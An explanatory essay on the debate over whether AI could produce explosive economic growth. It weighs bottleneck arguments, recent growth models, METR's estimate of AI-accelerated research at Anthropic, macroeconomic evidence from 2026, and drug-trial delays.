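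Aghion and colleagues trace this idea to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. In the standard example, farming, machines made food cheaper and people ate somewhat more, but not enough to make up for the lower price. They therefore spent a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on things whose production was harder to improve. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines eventually do almost every task, yet automated goods account for only about a third of GDP and workers earn the other two thirds.

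Ramani and Wang give a simpler example, an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size. In a real example from Aghion and colleagues, computers' calculation speeds have risen about a hundred-billionfold since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly over the same period, because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency. Even if AI could do every human task, intelligence might not help much with limits of that kind.

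Clancy could imagine AI steadily overcoming most of his bottlenecks, but by then the economy would consist largely of activities where extra intelligence helps least. This is the best answer to Besiroglu's point about investors. Investors do pursue the expensive tasks, but if a task is expensive because it takes a five-year wait or because audiences want a human performer, they may not be able to automate it however much they spend. The effect applies only to the extent that some sectors stay slow, and it would be much weaker if AI and robots could do nearly everything, which is the world to which Besiroglu attached his 65%.

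### How far to trust the models

Clancy also objected that many of Besiroglu's replies were speculative. Nobody knew whether AI could learn enough from parallel experiments, replace experiments with simulations or create enough wealth to force changes in the law. One combination of answers would lead to explosive growth, but he suspected that most would not. He also thought some of the replies were circular. The prediction that AI would overwhelm regulators assumed that it had already become very powerful, which a shortage of data or robots might prevent.

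Besiroglu could have made a similar complaint about Clancy's list, which contained almost no numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu later criticized arguments against explosive growth for failing to estimate how much growth each obstacle would still allow. A bottleneck that cut growth from 40% to 25% would be serious but would still leave growth explosive. Clancy gave no way to tell whether his bottlenecks would have a larger effect than that, and he was open about relying on judgment.

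Clancy ended by returning to his distrust of economic models. He accepted their implication that AI would speed up growth, but said "that's about as far as I would take them." He used a model in his own case too, though mainly to explain why growth had been steady in the past. Doubts about models support a wide range of forecasts more than a low one. To arrive at 10% or 20%, he also had to treat the past century as the best guide to the future.

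He thought these doubts applied to AI itself. If intelligence were powerful enough to predict how a new technology would transform the world, far more of it would be a powerful tool for remaking the world. If it isn't, AI's effects may be slower and smaller than many people expect. The comparison is incomplete, because inventors don't have to foresee everything. They can learn by trial and error, and AI could too. Its speed would depend on how long the experiments took and whether it had the robots to run them.

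## What others said, and the evidence on the points in dispute

Scott Alexander, who had an article in the same issue of Asterisk as the debate, thought both debaters had given too little weight to history before the past century. In his Astral Codex Ten post *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*, he wrote that growth had long been heading for a singularity in the 2020s and had left that path only around 1960. If so, AI would merely return growth to its old curve, and explosive growth would not deserve the low starting probability that people give to bizarre, unprecedented events.

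### The trend before 1960

A singularity, in this sense, is a date at which output would become infinite. Suppose an economy's growth rate doubles every time the economy doubles in size. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 200 years. Besiroglu's equations behave the same way once output can buy labor.

The important question is why the trend broke, since no real economy could follow such a curve to its end. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts the change at about 1880, when the demographic transition began and more output stopped leading to more people. That is 80 years before Alexander's date. World output could keep accelerating in the meantime because death rates fell in poorer countries and industrial methods spread to new places. In the United States, output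 per person grew at about 2% a year throughout. Catch-up growth, which can happen only once, therefore explains much of the later part of Alexander's trend.

The feedback loop behind the old curve ran through births, and it stopped because families chose to have fewer children. Growth would return to the curve only if something else took the place of births, so calling the curve "natural" is also misleading if it suggests that growth tends to return to it. AI could take the place of births if it replaced workers, but Clancy's doubts are about how soon it would, which can't be learned from population history. Alexander's point works better against anyone who treats 2% growth as normal, since it has been normal for only a small part of history.

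### How much automation is enough

Since 2023, economists have built models that combine Besiroglu's feedback loop with the partial automation Clancy expected. The models' results differ enormously.

Take the two growth equations from Besiroglu's argument and keep the human workforce constant. Let machines have a share x in both production and research, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly one. Growth then accelerates without limit if

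x + x·λ/(1−φ) > 1

With Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 0.32 for λ/(1−φ), growth would explode once machines did about 76% of the work, compared with perhaps 30% of production today, even if people kept the rest. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay comparing theories of growth, argues more generally that partial automation of production and research is enough if it goes far enough, on a standard version of semi-endogenous theory. With an elasticity below one, however, no fixed share short of 100% is enough, as in Clancy's model.

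Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the feedback loop to several kinds of research that help one another. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips might help researchers write software. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second loop. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

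The 5% figure doesn't directly refute Clancy. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as simple, and they say bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but Clancy argued that it wouldn't.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model, a type better known for linking the economy to the climate. In GATE, investors buy compute, compute allows AI to automate more tasks, automation raises output, and some of the output pays for more compute. The model includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to invest very quickly. When Epoch AI's researchers added further frictions, growth slowed less than they had expected. One likely reason is that investors in the model choose how much to spend, so they accept high costs when they expect high enough returns from automation. The model comes from Besiroglu's former organization and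 has much the same structure as his argument. It is useful for checking whether the argument is internally consistent, but it can't show that real investors or governments would behave this way.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is at the other extreme. Its model also has a feedback loop, and machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. But Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution below one and fit the model to the history of American industries. In their results, growth accelerates very slowly over the next 75 years. According to the paper's February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's 2026 post of the same name, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Jones and Tonetti warn that these numbers are preliminary.

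The acceleration is slow partly because the main gain from automating a task, in their account, comes after a machine takes it over, as machines improve faster than people do. In the March version of the paper, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labor on a typical task. Suppose a machine starts out as good as the worker it replaces and then gains three points a year on the worker. After ten years it is about 34% ahead, which is a solid improvement, but on only one task among very many.

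Weak links also limit the gains from automation. Software makes up roughly 2% of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, an unlimited supply of free software would make the economy about 2% richer, or 4% if the people who used to write it moved to other work. This result depends on what counts as software. If AI could do a third of all the tasks in the economy, the same calculation would give a gain of 50%, or 125% if the workers moved.

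Jones has also considered a scenario with much faster progress, called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the rule of thumb about the rapid improvement of computer chips. According to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply by the blogger Bayesian Investor to a talk Jones gave, growth in this scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. That is below Clancy's threshold of 20%, but far more than an extra 4% of output. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

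In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The choice of data probably matters as much. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades of past automation, while Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI. Each choice builds in an answer to the question Clancy and Besiroglu left unresolved, whether AI will automate work faster than earlier machines did.

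### Faster AI research

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

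METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured improvement with an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

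Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the finding supports Besiroglu on a point that was hypothetical in 2023. AI now appears to be speeding up the invention of better AI, and METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

METR's results don't show that the economy will soon grow faster. METR measured performance on tasks with clear answers, and models could improve twice as fast on those without doing any more of a nurse's or a builder's work. Firms also have to use the models. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all.

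In the fuller example of Clancy's version of the task model, population growth of 0.7% and automation of 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year add up to 3%. If AI improving twice as fast meant that machines took over tasks twice as fast throughout the economy, the total would rise to 5.3%, and an economy that had been growing at 2% would grow at about 3.5%. To reach 20% growth, automation would have to run about 13 times as fast as before, which would take four doublings.

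In an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil doubted that AI systems improving their own software would lead to a sudden "intelligence explosion." Besiroglu compared the phrase to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion," since engines were only one of many things that had to change together. He and Erdil expected growth to come from automating work across the whole economy, rather than from AI research alone, and thought this could eventually make output double every year or two. But they expected full automation to take decades. Besiroglu was by then confident about the size of the acceleration and fairly cautious about its date. In the 2023 version of their paper, he and Erdil had written that high confidence in explosive growth "seems currently unwarranted."

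### What has reached the economy

In February 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen explained on the blog Marginal Revolution why he expected AI to take off slowly. Much of the economy is in sectors such as government, education and health care, which adopt new technology slowly. As Baumol observed, slow sectors also tend to grow as a share of GDP. Cowen also expected bottlenecks like those Clancy described. He argued that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of those drugs that reached patients would depend on how quickly they were approved.

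He guessed that AI would raise growth by about half a percentage point a year. If growth rose from 2% to 2.5%, incomes would double in 28 years instead of 35. That difference is large over a lifetime but hard to notice in any one year.

Evidence from 2026 is closer to Cowen's guess than to explosive growth, though much of it measures something else. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect of data centers on the American economy. Spending on data centers and the equipment inside them had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Spending above the earlier trend came to about 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumed that three quarters of this went on imports, which add nothing to American output. On that assumption, the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom.

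These figures describe the effect of buying the equipment. They would be much the same if the data centers turned out to be useless, so they can't show whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman left productivity out of the simulation and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large." Carollo and colleagues also judged the effect on productivity small so far, and thought the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI.

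Furman expects AI to raise productivity further. In July 2026 he told Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, that it might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng 2026) reported that he thought productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, but not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley imagine. He estimated that perhaps one firm in ten had worked out how to use AI well, while most had barely started and some had become less productive as their staff experimented with it. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more pessimistic. He told the same outlet that American productivity growth had slowed in 2026 and that he could find no "AI miracle" in the data.

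The table puts the forecasts on one scale, assuming that Cowen's half point and Furman's full point each start in 2026 and continue. The last row shows a decade of 20% growth instead of 2%, then a return to normal.

| Forecast or case | Extra output by 2040 | Extra output by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 4% | 19% |
| Cowen | 7% | 18% |
| Furman | 15% | 40% |
| Ten years of explosive growth | about 410% | about 410% |

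Cowen's guess and the model by Jones and Tonetti lead to almost the same outcome by 2060. But the first three rows forecast the effects of AI as these economists expect it to develop, whereas Clancy and Besiroglu asked what would happen if AI could do most or all human work. The AI of 2026 can't yet do that across the economy, so slow growth this year isn't evidence against Besiroglu's 65%. It does count against the view that impressive AI would raise GDP quickly before it could replace most workers.

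### Proofs and drug trials

Mathematics has almost none of the obstacles on Clancy's list. A proof needs no laboratory, raw materials or license, it doesn't depend on waiting for crops to grow or patients to recover, and a computer can often check it. Clancy had predicted that some fields would escape the bottlenecks and advance very quickly but do little for GDP. Mathematics could well be one of them, although some new proofs might be useful elsewhere.

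Drug development looks very different. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Phase 3 is the last large test before approval. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says AI has helped the company get from nothing to a drug candidate in as little as nine months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he told reporters (Proffitt 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The trial's lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if all went well, according to Insilico's announcement of the first dose.

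Insilico expects to spend 26 months of that time finding 320 suitable patients, which is the longest stage. It plans to enroll the last one in November 2028, report first results in December 2029, apply for approval in March 2030 and receive it that September. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and more intelligence wouldn't shorten that year unless researchers found an earlier sign that the drug works. But if Insilico could enroll the patients in six months, approval would come after a little over two years instead of four. Besiroglu thought a rich economy in a hurry would pay to remove delays of this kind.

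On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2024, Clancy again argued that frictions throughout the economy might prevent explosive growth. The rentosertib trial is one such friction, but a four-year delay need not slow growth permanently. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs and companies tested them all at the same time, patients would still wait until about 2030 for the first, but could then get ten times as many new drugs every year. A fixed delay holds growth down permanently only if researchers need the result of one trial to begin the next, or if the trials compete for something scarce. Ten trials like Insilico's would need 3,200 patients with the same lung disease, and the company expects to need about 50 sites to find the 320 for its own trial.
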